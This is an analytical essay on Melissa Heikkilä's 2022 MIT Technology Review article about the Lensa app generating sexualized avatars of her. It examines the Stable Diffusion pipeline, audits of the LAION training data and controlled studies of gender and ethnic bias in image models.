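# Melissa Heikkilä's "The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent"

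## The app, the article and Heikkilä's test on her own photographs

*The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent* is an article by the reporter Melissa Heikkilä, published in MIT Technology Review on 12 December 2022. Heikkilä gave her selfies to Lensa, a photo-editing app, which generated 100 portraits of her. Sixteen showed her topless, and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualized poses. She had not asked for such images, and the app had portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts, explorers and inventors. She attributed the difference to the images scraped from the web to train the app's underlying model, and to decisions people at the companies had made.

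Prisma Labs, a software company in Sunnyvale, California, launched Lensa in 2018 as a retouching tool. In November 2022 it added Magic Avatars, a paid feature that turns a user's selfies into stylized portraits, and people began posting theirs on social media. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Lensa was installed 12.6 million times worldwide between 1 and 11 December, up from 1.8 million in the previous eleven days (9to5Mac, 2022). The United States accounted for 3.6 million of the December installs. Users spent more than $29 million on the app in 12 days, according to figures cited in Miltner's (2024) study of the press coverage, *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*. Heikkilä's article came out at the height of the app's use, on a day when Lensa ranked first in the US App Store. Downloads fell from 19.3 million in December to 1.4 million in January, according to Statista.

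### How selfies became avatars

A customer uploaded 10 to 20 photographs and chose a gender setting, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) lists as "male," "female" or "other". Lensa, rather than the customer, supplied the prompt, the text describing what an image generator should draw. Artnet News reported that the app used specific prompts for each style of portrait. The Prisma Labs team created the styles, and Built In's *Lensa's AI-Generated Photos Are Taking Social Media by Storm* gives their number as 20.

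The drawing was done by Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and that the company Stability AI had released openly in August 2022. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture is left. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes how a model learns to do this. An encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller set of numbers, and the training procedure mixes random noise into them. The model then sees the noisy version together with the image's caption and has to estimate the noise. Training reduces the error

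$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed image after $t$ steps of added noise, $c$ is the caption in numerical form, $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. After enough captioned images, the model can begin with pure noise and a new text and work backwards to a picture that fits the text. Where the text leaves something open (a pose, a neckline) the model fills it in with whatever tended to go with such words in training.

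On its own, Stable Diffusion would draw a random person. To make it draw a particular customer, Prisma Labs made a new copy of the model for every order and trained it further on the customer's photographs. Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained* says this took about ten minutes on average. After the copy had produced the whole batch of avatars, the company deleted both the copy and the photographs. A second order required training again from scratch. Guinness writes in *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits* that the images resembled "a real person instead of the abstract idea of one", at least some of the time.

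Prisma Labs only outlines the extra training, but Ruiz, Li and colleagues had published a technique of this kind in *DreamBooth* in August 2022. They take three to five pictures of one subject, such as a dog, and label them all "a V dog", where V stands for a rare string of characters that means almost nothing to the model. Further training ties V to that dog. The label includes the ordinary word "dog" so that the model can use what it learned about dogs in general to show this one running or asleep, even if no photograph did. The extra training could also make the model draw every dog like this one. To prevent that, Ruiz and colleagues add a second term to the training error, computed on generic dogs that the model drew before the extra training.

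If Lensa worked this way, with a word such as "woman" or "man" in place of "dog", then each avatar combined a face from the user's photographs with much that the model had learned about women or men in general. The body probably came from this general knowledge, because the photographs showed little below the neck. Mia Mercado noted in The Cut's *Why Do All My AI Avatars Have Huge Boobs?* that Lensa recommended headshots and advised against full-body pictures.

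The source was LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture, and used this text as the caption. They then removed pairs whose captions were unrelated to the images, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs to match images with text. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, which are close together when the caption suits the image. They dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

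The filter tested whether caption and image matched, so pornographic images with accurate captions could pass. Schuhmann and colleagues ran a separate NSFW classifier, software that estimates whether an image is sexual, and it flagged 3% of the images, roughly 175 million. They tagged these images but left them in the dataset so that users could decide what to do with them. They advised against deploying models trained on LAION-5B without carefully examining the models' biases.

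Heikkilä writes that Stable Diffusion "is built using LAION-5B". Its developers trained it on parts of that collection: the 2.32 billion pairs with English captions, a high-resolution subset, and a subset that software had selected as visually attractive. Stable Diffusion itself also uses a CLIP model to turn prompts into numbers, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) explains. A skewed association in CLIP could therefore affect both which images the generator learned from and how it interpreted the words "woman" or "Asian" in prompts.

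### What Heikkilä found

Besides the 16 topless avatars and the 14 in skimpy clothes and sexualized poses, Heikkilä got a couple in which she seemed to be crying. She has Asian heritage, and she thought this was the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. It gave her "generic Asian women" who looked as if they came from anime, video games or pornography. A white female colleague fared much better, with "a couple of nudes" and occasional cleavage. A colleague of Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's.

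She then ran her pictures through the app again with the gender set to male. This time she was clothed and in neutral poses, and in several images she wore a white coat that could have been a chef's or a doctor's. But the app also returned some female nudes and sexualized poses.

The next day, Heikkilä wrote in The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter, that she looked assertive in the male portraits and, most important to her, could recognize herself. She could not recognize herself in the female ones, although her colleagues and friends had been recognizable in theirs. She guessed that the male setting "probably applied a different set of prompts". She had often met men with fixed ideas about Asian women but had not expected the same from software, and she found it "crushingly disappointing".

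Heikkilä attributes her results to the training data and to the companies' choices. Ryan Steed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, emphasized the companies' choices in an interview with her. Stability AI told her that Lensa did not appear to have used the safety filter that came with the original model, and Prisma Labs replied that "sporadic sexualization" happens to people of all genders.

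### How far the counts can be trusted

Thirty sexualized images in 100 is a high rate, and bad luck is unlikely to explain it. If each avatar were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 22% to 40%.

The avatars were not independent draws, though. If Prisma Labs' description holds for Heikkilä's order, all 100 came from one copy of the model, trained once on one set of photographs, and shared a small number of style prompts. Mercado's pack of 100 was divided into ten styles. Suppose Heikkilä's was too, with ten images per style, and that results within a style had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative assumption, since nobody has published the figure). The 100 images would then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 16% to 49%. A single style that nearly always produced nudes could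 account for a good part of the total, but Heikkilä gives no breakdown by style, so this can't be checked.

All of this concerns only the rate for Heikkilä's own face. Conclusions about Asian women, or women, as a group depend much more on the number of people than on the number of images. If her white colleague also ordered 100 avatars, and "a couple of nudes" means two, chance would produce a gap of 16 against two less than once in 500 tries, provided the images were independent. That would be good evidence that the two packs differed, but weak evidence that ethnicity was the reason, because two women differ in many other ways, including their choice of selfies. With three women in the comparison, two of Asian heritage and one white, the white woman would have the lowest rate one time in three even if ethnicity made no difference.

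Other people's summaries tended to overlook this. *Avatars Gone Wild*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the app produced fewer sexualized images "of white women", but Heikkilä had described only one white woman. It also reports that the male setting produced fewer still, a ranking for which she gives no numbers. Her male colleagues' results are even weaker evidence for a comparison. The article's subheading describes their avatars as astronauts, explorers and inventors, but she does not say how many men there were, how many avatars they ordered or whether any of those were sexualized.

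Reporters who get 100 pleasant portraits also have less to write about, so published accounts may overrepresent bad results. Plenty of users were pleased, including the Artnet News reporter, who loved being made to look like "an alien fairy goddess." First-person tests can show that something happens, sometimes very often to one person, but they are a poor way to find out how often it happens to everybody.

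### Other reporters' tests

Another user's results support Heikkilä's. Mercado, who is half white and half Filipina, uploaded 13 photographs, only two of which showed a hint of cleavage. About a quarter of her 100 avatars had a greatly enlarged chest. The closeness of that figure to Heikkilä's 30% means little, because Mercado counted exaggerated bodies, while Heikkilä counted nudity, scant clothing and poses.

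Alaina Demopoulos, a features writer at The Guardian, received nudes of herself from the app and then tried it on photographs of the aviator Amelia Earhart, the feminist writer Betty Friedan and the congresswoman Shirley Chisholm. All three came back sexualized, and Earhart was naked, Demopoulos told the radio station KCRW in an interview that Chiriguayo and Ta wrote up in *Lensa AI portrait app may be using old beauty standards*. These results add to Heikkilä's evidence because the women had not posed for flattering selfies and none of them was Asian. They suggest that the problem affected women generally, even if it affected Asian women more. Olivia Snow, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in Wired that the app had also produced sexualized images from photographs of her as a child, which its terms of use forbade.

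Two other tests had different results from Heikkilä's. When a TechCrunch reporter uploaded 15 ordinary photographs of a well-known actor, the avatars were harmless. Topless avatars appeared, 11 in 100, only after the reporter added five doctored nude pictures, so the photographs a user uploaded could make a large difference. Nicole Clark, who is Taiwanese and white, wrote Polygon's *Lensa's viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022). She submitted 19 images and got 100 avatars, with no nudes and only one with what she called "random cleavage".

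However, Clark ran her test on 13 December, the same day Prisma Labs announced that it had adjusted the model to make nudity less likely and would blur any that still appeared. The new measures may explain her clean result, or she may have got the same result without them. Either way, it is not evidence against what Heikkilä found before the change.

### The same face with a different setting

The switch from female to male is the most informative comparison in the article because Heikkilä's heritage, her features and the underlying model all stayed the same. Changing the gender setting still made a large difference, which suggests that the training data alone did not determine what a woman with her face would look like.

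Mercado's test suggests why. She bought a second pack of 100 for her husband, who is white, and compared the styles the app assigned each of them. Both packs included Anime, Stylish and Cosmic. Her other styles were Light, Fantasy, Kawaii, Pop, Iridescent, Focus and Fairy Princess, while his were Superhero, Mystical, Sci-fi, Astronaut, Adventure, Cyborg and Rock Star. None of his avatars seemed oversexualized to her. Her husband is a different person with different photographs, so his results prove little about bias in the model, but the two lists of styles are direct evidence about the app. Seven of the ten styles changed with the gender setting, so men came back as astronauts partly because Prisma Labs had put an Astronaut style in their pack.

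This fits Heikkilä's guess about different prompts, and it also limits what her comparison can show. Switching to male probably changed several things at once: the styles, the wording of the prompts within each style, and perhaps the word that the extra training attached to her face. It also meant training a new copy of the model, which would have varied somewhat even with the same setting. Any of these changes could explain why she was clothed in the new portraits. It is also unclear why they looked more like her. Ruiz and colleagues found that their technique worked less well with the wrong class word, so calling a woman a man should, if anything, have made the portraits worse. Perhaps the prompts for the men's styles described more ordinary faces and fewer anime heroines.

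The female nudes that appeared under the male setting suggest that the model was at least partly responsible. It is unlikely that Prisma Labs wrote prompts for naked women into the men's pack. More probably, the model had learned Heikkilä's face from the extra training, and something in her face triggered sexualized images even when the app's prompt specified a man. Heikkilä does not say how many of these images she got, so it is unclear how strong this effect was. To measure how much the model and the app each contributed, someone would have to change a single word in an otherwise fixed prompt and repeat this over many images and many faces. Lensa's customers could not do this because the app did not let them edit the prompt.

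## What audits of the training images found

Lensa's customers could not see the app's prompts, but anyone could inspect the images used to train Stable Diffusion, because LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled them, published its collections. Heikkilä explains that the web is full of pictures of naked or barely dressed women and of racist and sexist stereotypes, and that Stable Diffusion learns this skew from LAION-5B, which was copied from the web. She adds in her MIT Technology Review article that the more often something appears in the data, such as Asian women in sexually graphic scenes, the stronger the model's association becomes. Aylin Caliskan, who studies AI bias at the University of Washington, told Heikkilä for the magazine's newsletter that she feared generated images would flood the internet and become training data for later models, perpetuating the skew.

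The training data could explain Heikkilä's avatars only if it linked sexual images to women more than to men, and to Asian women more than to white women, and if those links carried over to the model. The large amount of pornography on the web is not enough by itself.

### Searching for "Asian"

Heikkilä's own evidence about the data comes from a search she says she reported in September 2022, just after Stable Diffusion came out. According to her December article, searching the model's dataset for words such as "Asian" returned "almost exclusively porn". She does not name the search tool or say how many results she looked at. Her article of 16 September, *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022), describes a site that could have been used for this search, Have I Been Trained. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched it so that people could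 look for their own work in LAION-5B. But that article is about the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski and doesn't mention a search for "Asian".

Stable Diffusion learned from only part of LAION-5B. The technologist Andy Baio analyzed 12 million of the 600 million images that he counted as its training set, and a large share came from Pinterest and from art shops such as Fine Art America. A search of the whole collection may therefore make the training images look worse than they were. However, according to a Stanford report quoted by IT World Canada, version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion did learn from a wide range of material, "both explicit and otherwise".

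Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe ran similar searches a year before Heikkilä. Their paper, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), examined LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, soon after its release. They typed harmless words into LAION's search page. "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and even "big" and "small" returned images from pornographic websites. Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of female celebrities.

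Such results show that the images are in the dataset, but not how common they are. The search page used CLIP to find the images that best matched the query, rather than looking words up in the captions. If CLIP associates "Asian" with pornography, pornographic images will come first even if they are a tiny minority of the pictures of Asian people, and a collection of 400 million images has enough of them to fill the screen. Birhane and colleagues raised this objection themselves, because LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images were NSFW, and they decided to count such images.

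### Counting words in captions

They downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 413.9 million pairs and selected those with "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" or "Nun" in the caption. Then they checked whether the caption or address contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a swear word. The last column below shows how many of these hits LAION's own software had tagged as NSFW.

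| Word in caption | Pairs found | With a sexual term | Share | Tagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% | 273 |

Of the 34,516 captions that contain "Desi", 11,782 (34.1%) also contain one of the seven terms. Only about one caption in 12,000 contains "Desi", so these pairs barely affect the amount of pornography in the dataset as a whole. But what a model learns to draw for a word depends on what accompanies that word when it occurs. The overall rate can therefore be below 1% even if the data is heavily skewed for particular groups.

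The count has serious gaps for Heikkilä's purposes. Birhane and colleagues did not count "Asian". They also did not count "European", "white" or "man", so there is no good baseline to compare the 34% with. "Nun" is the only word in the table that doesn't refer to an ethnic group, and it is a poor baseline because nuns are themselves a pornographic theme.

The list of terms was also crude. If the program matched strings of letters rather than whole words, "hot" would match "photo" and "hotel", and an innocent picture stored at an address containing "photos" would count as sexual. The paper doesn't say which method the program used. It probably matched whole words when selecting the captions, since a search for the letters "desi" would have caught "design", which must occur in far more than 34,516 of 414 million captions. It's less clear whether it did so for the sexual terms, especially in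 web addresses, where words often run together. The list also left out obvious terms such as "nude" and "naked", so it would have missed some pornography.

LAION's tags marked only 1.4% of the "Desi" hits as NSFW and 79% as unlikely to be NSFW, although LAION said its tagging erred on the side of flagging too much. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the tags were unreliable, but the figures would be the same if many of the hits were harmless photographs, and the researchers did come across harmless images with obscene captions. Someone would have to look at a random sample of the 11,782 images to find out, and their paper reports no such check.

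### How LAION differs from the web

LAION-5B is a selection of images from the internet, though Heikkilä treats it as a copy, and the way LAION selected them could have made the skew worse. LAION included only images with alt-text, which most people never write. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 9.2 million tweets in which 0.1% had it. Pornographic sites have a commercial reason to write it, because search engines use it to find images. Birhane and colleagues even say that most images with alt-text that can be scraped are pornographic. This is hard to reconcile with LAION-5B, where the classifier of Schuhmann and colleagues flagged only 3% of images. But the selection could still have made the skew worse if pornographic sites caption their images more often than other people do.

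The CLIP filter may have added to the skew, because CLIP has its own biases. Birhane and colleagues tested it on an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they wrote themselves. CLIP gave "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" a similarity of 0.28, and gave a caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit 0.31. LAION-400M's cutoff was 0.3, so the filter would have dropped the correct caption and kept the sexist one. We can't tell from one photograph with invented captions how often the filter did this to real captions.

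*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other factor, while its architecture hardly mattered. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased. Caliskan co-wrote the paper, and the result supports her emphasis on data. But the paper measured whether a model associates a group more with pleasant or unpleasant things, and a model could associate women with pleasant things and still sexualize them.

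### What the people in the pictures were doing

Counting words reveals little about the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find people in the 91% of the collection that was still online when they downloaded it in September 2022, and to label about 200 million of them by perceived gender and ethnicity. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, but could not assign an ethnicity to more than half. Where it did assign one, it agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was only moderate. Both the humans and the software often confused certain groups, including East Asian and Southeast Asian people.

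An AI model then wrote a description of each person, and Girrbach and colleagues looked for the topics most closely tied to each group. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t) = \log \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of descriptions that concern group $i$, $P(t)$ is the share that concern topic $t$, and $P(i,t)$ is the share that concern both. Suppose 2% of the descriptions are of East Asian women and 1% are about anime. If the two were unrelated, 0.02% of the descriptions would be both. If the real figure is 0.06%, that is three times the expected share, so the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the two occur together less often than they would by chance.

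Anime and comics had the strongest association with East Asian women, followed by Chinese culture, school and languages, Asian car brands, and pets and dolls. This fits Heikkilä's complaint that the app turned her into an anime character. But anime also ranked first for East Asian men, with an even higher score. The association can therefore explain the style of her avatars, but not why she was mostly clothed when she told the app she was male.

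No sexual topic appears in the list of 20 for East Asian women or for any other group of women, unless contraception counts. This is limited evidence against what Heikkilä found in her search, because PMI measures how distinctive a topic is, not how common it is. "Mitsubishi" ranks third for East Asian women, though presumably few of them were photographed with a Mitsubishi. Sexual images could be much more common than images with Mitsubishis and still miss the list if they were also common for other women. The topics were also limited to two ready-made lists, one from Google for classifying text and one from the news industry, and the model that wrote the descriptions may have understated nudity.

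Still, if almost all the pictures of East Asian women in the data were pornographic, there would probably have been some sign of it. More likely, one finding is about the word "Asian" and the other is about pictures of Asian women. Pornographic sites use "Asian" as a category, while the caption of an ordinary photograph of a woman in Seoul is more likely to give her name or job. The word could therefore be heavily associated with pornography in the data even if most pictures of Asian women were not pornographic.

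Lensa asked its users for a gender but not for an ethnicity. Unless Prisma Labs added the word "Asian" to the prompts, Heikkilä's face must have led the app to produce sexual images. The model would have had to learn to associate women who look like her with nudity. It could have learned this from pornography captioned "Asian," which also shows faces, but neither audit measured that link.

### Does the model follow the data?

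Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether a gender skew in the data carries over to the models. They took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and looked up the LAION-400M captions containing each one. They calculated what share of the accompanying images showed women, leaving out mixed groups. Then they had Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 and 1.4 generate 100 images per word from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", and calculated the share of women again. They compared the two shares only for words with at least 100 captions.

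They fitted a straight line that predicts the second share from the first and reported

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_c$ is the share of women the model drew for word $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all words. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the data counts predict the model's behavior perfectly, and 0 that they are no help at all. The result was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the photographs used in the test. Hence the paper's summary that simple counts predict 60 to 70% of gender bias in these models.

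This result is the best evidence for the last step of Heikkilä's explanation. It is more impressive because Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on the collection that Girrbach and colleagues counted. The remaining third could come from indirect associations between words or from the models amplifying what they learned. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more.

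However, the test measured which gender the model draws for a given word, not what the people were wearing. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who weren't white. It is reasonable to expect sexual associations to pass from data to model in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

### What became of the data

Some companies had already acted on concerns about training data before Heikkilä's article appeared. According to Fortune (2023), Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator trained on a LAION dataset, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and "harmful social stereotypes". In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which made sexual images harder to generate, a change Fortune (2022) attributes to a clean-up of the training data. A spokesperson told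 Heikkilä that part of the method was to remove images that occurred many times.

LAION-5B stayed online for another year. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION took its datasets down because of this material, not because of the skew Heikkilä had described, and told Fortune (2023) that it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reported.

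Checking her explanation against the original images has become harder because LAION distributes links to images rather than the images themselves, and links stop working. In Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, the Stanford study's author said that about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. Stable Diffusion may have learned from the images that those links once led to.

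The most useful audit would count sexual images of women by ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier studies of LAION and similar datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, occupations and rare concepts. One of them, by Díaz and colleagues (2024), covers sexualized content, but for words describing queer identities. A researcher could now use Girrbach and colleagues' labels to make the missing count, by running an NSFW classifier over the pictures labelled as East Asian women and comparing the rate with the rates for white women and East Asian men. Girrbach and colleagues share the ethnicity labels only on request, with researchers who accept their terms of use.

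## What controlled experiments on the models found

An audit of the training images can show that a model could have learned a skewed association. To test whether it did, researchers generate many pictures from a prompt, change one word, generate many more and compare the two sets. They need many pictures because each one starts from different random noise. If the averages of the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the changed word must be the reason. Researchers could do this with Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had released the model itself.

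Much of the evidence comes from two University of Washington studies. Aylin Caliskan, the main expert in Heikkilä's article, co-wrote both, so they are not an independent check on what she told Heikkilä. They do give figures for her claims that others can examine.

### Photographs of women and men at work

Caliskan told MIT Technology Review that CLIP links women with sexual content and men with careers "in any important domain". *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on nine CLIP models. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth was OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-400M.

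The researchers took 20 photographs of women and 20 of men from image searches for "female CEO" and "male CEO", and did the same for doctors and scientists. They left out sexually suggestive pictures. For each photograph $w$ they calculated

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b}\cos(w,b)$$

where $a$ runs through phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", $b$ runs through job titles such as "manager" and "executive", and $\cos$ is CLIP's measure of how well a text fits an image. The effect size is the gap between the women's average and the men's, divided by the standard deviation of all 40 photographs:

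$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{men}}}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For business, the effect was as high as 1.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman's photograph would score higher than a randomly chosen man's about 85% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The effect was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for business and in seven for medicine, but in only three for science, so the claim about "any important domain" is too strong. The most relevant model is ViT-L/14, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses its text encoder. In that model, the effect was large for medicine (1.11), medium for business (0.68) and absent for science (−0.07).

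A high $d$ doesn't prove that CLIP associates women with sex, though, because $s$ is a difference between two similarities. Suppose the sexual phrases have a similarity of 0.18 with both the women and the men, while the job titles have a similarity of 0.24 with the women and 0.28 with the men. The women then score −0.06 and the men −0.10, which would count as a sexual association with women even though only the job-title similarities differ. The published effect sizes combine both similarities, so some of the effect could come from the stereotype that executives are men.

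A more tightly controlled experiment in the same paper used photographs of ten white women, each showing the same emotions in a black shirt and in a black bra. In seven of the nine models, phrases such as "angry woman" matched the pictures in a shirt significantly better than the ones in a bra, and the effect was largest in OpenCLIP. This is good evidence that a woman's clothing changes how CLIP matches her picture to words, but it doesn't explain why an app would undress her.

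### Sexualized output from plain prompts

In the test closest to Heikkilä's experience, Wolfe and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and an older image generator, VQGAN-CLIP, plain prompts containing an age and the word "girl" or "boy". They made 100 pictures per prompt and counted the sexualized ones with an NSFW classifier. With Stable Diffusion, the rate reached 42% for prompts naming girls, including one that gave the age as 18, so the problem extended to adults. For boys, the rate never passed 9% with either generator.

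These are the highest rates from several prompts, not averages, but a gap of 42 to 9 in samples of 100 is too large to be due to chance. The prompts didn't ask for sexual content or include styles like Lensa's, so the model could evidently produce this difference without an app.

To check whether the classifier flagged women more readily than men, two of the researchers independently labelled 200 pictures of 18-year-olds. They judged 75% and 88% of the female pictures to be sexualized, while the classifier flagged 47%. For the male pictures, their figures were 9% and 12%, and the classifier's was 3%. So the classifier missed sexualized pictures of both sexes, and the gap between the sexes was larger in percentage points by the researchers' labels. Their criterion was broad and included pictures that framed the body without the face. They also checked only VQGAN-CLIP's output, so the classifier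 may have done better or worse on Stable Diffusion's.

### Women from 27 countries

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) varied nationality in their prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whereas Wolfe and colleagues did not vary ethnicity in theirs. They started from "a front-facing photo of a person", replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", and added one of six continents or 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures for each of the resulting 136 prompts, or 6,800 in all.

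They had set out to learn whom the model draws when a prompt says only "a person", but the safety filter kept replacing pictures of women from certain countries with black squares. The pattern "sort of hit us in the face," Ghosh told the University of Washington (2023). They then ran the classifier that Wolfe and colleagues had used and averaged its score for "sexy", a category for sexually explicit pictures that are not pornography. The average was 0.26 for "woman" and 0.04 for "man", and some scores for individual countries were much higher.

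| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among five categories, but the paper gives Colombian women averages of 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", which add up to 1.24. The scores therefore can't be simple averages over the same 50 pictures. The paper also gives two figures for British women, 0.16 in its table and 0.11 in its text. But the difference between Venezuela and Japan is far too large for these discrepancies to matter much. Ghosh and Caliskan also saw a difference when they looked at the pictures themselves, as those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American,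 Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasized breasts and hips.

### The low score for Japan

Japanese women have the lowest score of the 11 nationalities in Ghosh and Caliskan's table, although Heikkilä wrote that Lensa had a "fetish for Asian women". Their low score counts against any general rule that Stable Diffusion sexualizes Asian women most. The score for Indian women is three times as high, which suggests that "Asian women" is too broad a category. The table has no figure for Chinese women, who would be the best comparison for Heikkilä's colleague of Chinese heritage.

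The low score Ghosh and Caliskan found for Japanese women doesn't contradict what happened to Heikkilä, because their test differed from hers in several ways. They tested version 2 of Stable Diffusion, while Lensa most likely used version 1, since version 2.0 came out only in late November 2022, just as Magic Avatars was taking off. Stability AI had filtered adult content from the training images for version 2. If pornography captioned "Asian" caused Heikkilä's avatars, removing it should have lowered the score for Japanese women. But Ghosh and Caliskan didn't run the same prompts on version 1, so it is unknown whether the score was ever high.

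The prompts also differed from Lensa's. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for a photo, while Lensa's styles included anime, and the two may produce very different pictures of an East Asian woman. The researchers wrote "from Asia" instead of "Asian" to avoid confusing a continent with an ethnicity, but "Asian" is the word that returned pornography when Heikkilä and others searched the LAION collections. Heikkilä's avatars also started from her selfies, not from the name of a country. A closer test would train version 1 on the faces of many women of different ethnicities and use the same styles for all of them.

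### The safety filter and Lensa's adjustment

According to Stability AI's spokesperson, the safety filter that Lensa appeared not to use would have removed outputs like Heikkilä's. This is plausible for the 16 topless avatars but doubtful for the other 14, in which she wore very little. When Ghosh and Caliskan asked for pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, the filter blacked out 17 of 150, and the rest still had average scores between 0.63 and 0.77. The filter also flags harmless pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) did not use it for measurements because it flagged too many of them, but considered it suitable for warning users.

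A filter on finished pictures also does not change the model. If it had caught all 16 topless avatars and the app had not generated replacements, Heikkilä would have received 84 of the 100 portraits she paid for, while a man would probably have received nearly all of his.

Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes earlier, steering the model away from such content while it generates the image. Ghosh and Caliskan tried it informally on the prompts that had scored 0.6 to 0.8, and the scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, still above the 0.32 for American women without it.

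According to Heikkilä, Prisma Labs described a different remedy in a blog post, saying it had adapted the relationship between certain words and images to reduce bias. Its spokesperson gave no details. The company may have changed the numbers that represent a word such as "woman", or trained the model further on more ordinary pictures of women. Without the details, or counts from before and after the change, nobody outside the company can say how well it worked. It is also unclear whether Heikkilä ordered her avatars before or after the change.

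### What Stable Diffusion 2.0 left out

Heikkilä writes that Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered content partly by removing images that occurred many times. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that the developers removed duplicates, using a perceptual hash, a short code that is the same for nearly identical pictures. But Heikkilä's account leaves out the step that mattered more. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, which doesn't mention removing duplicates, reports that the company removed adult content with LAION's NSFW filter.

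Her explanation of why removing duplicates would help is weaker. She argues that repetition strengthens an association. This is true of a repeated theme, but removing duplicates only removes copies of the same picture, so a thousand different pornographic pictures of Asian women would all stay in the data. Developers usually remove duplicates because models tend to memorize and reproduce pictures that appear often in the training data. Removing them would reduce the skew only if pornographic pictures had more copies than others. That may be so, since such sites copy freely from one another, but it would need measuring.

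The NSFW filter did address sexualization, but Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, wanted it to prevent the model from producing images of child abuse, not to treat women more fairly. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he argued an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual content. He also pointed out that users could put sexual content back by training the model further. Lensa did this kind of training for every customer, so an app's developers could undo the filtering deliberately, or by accident if customers uploaded revealing pictures.

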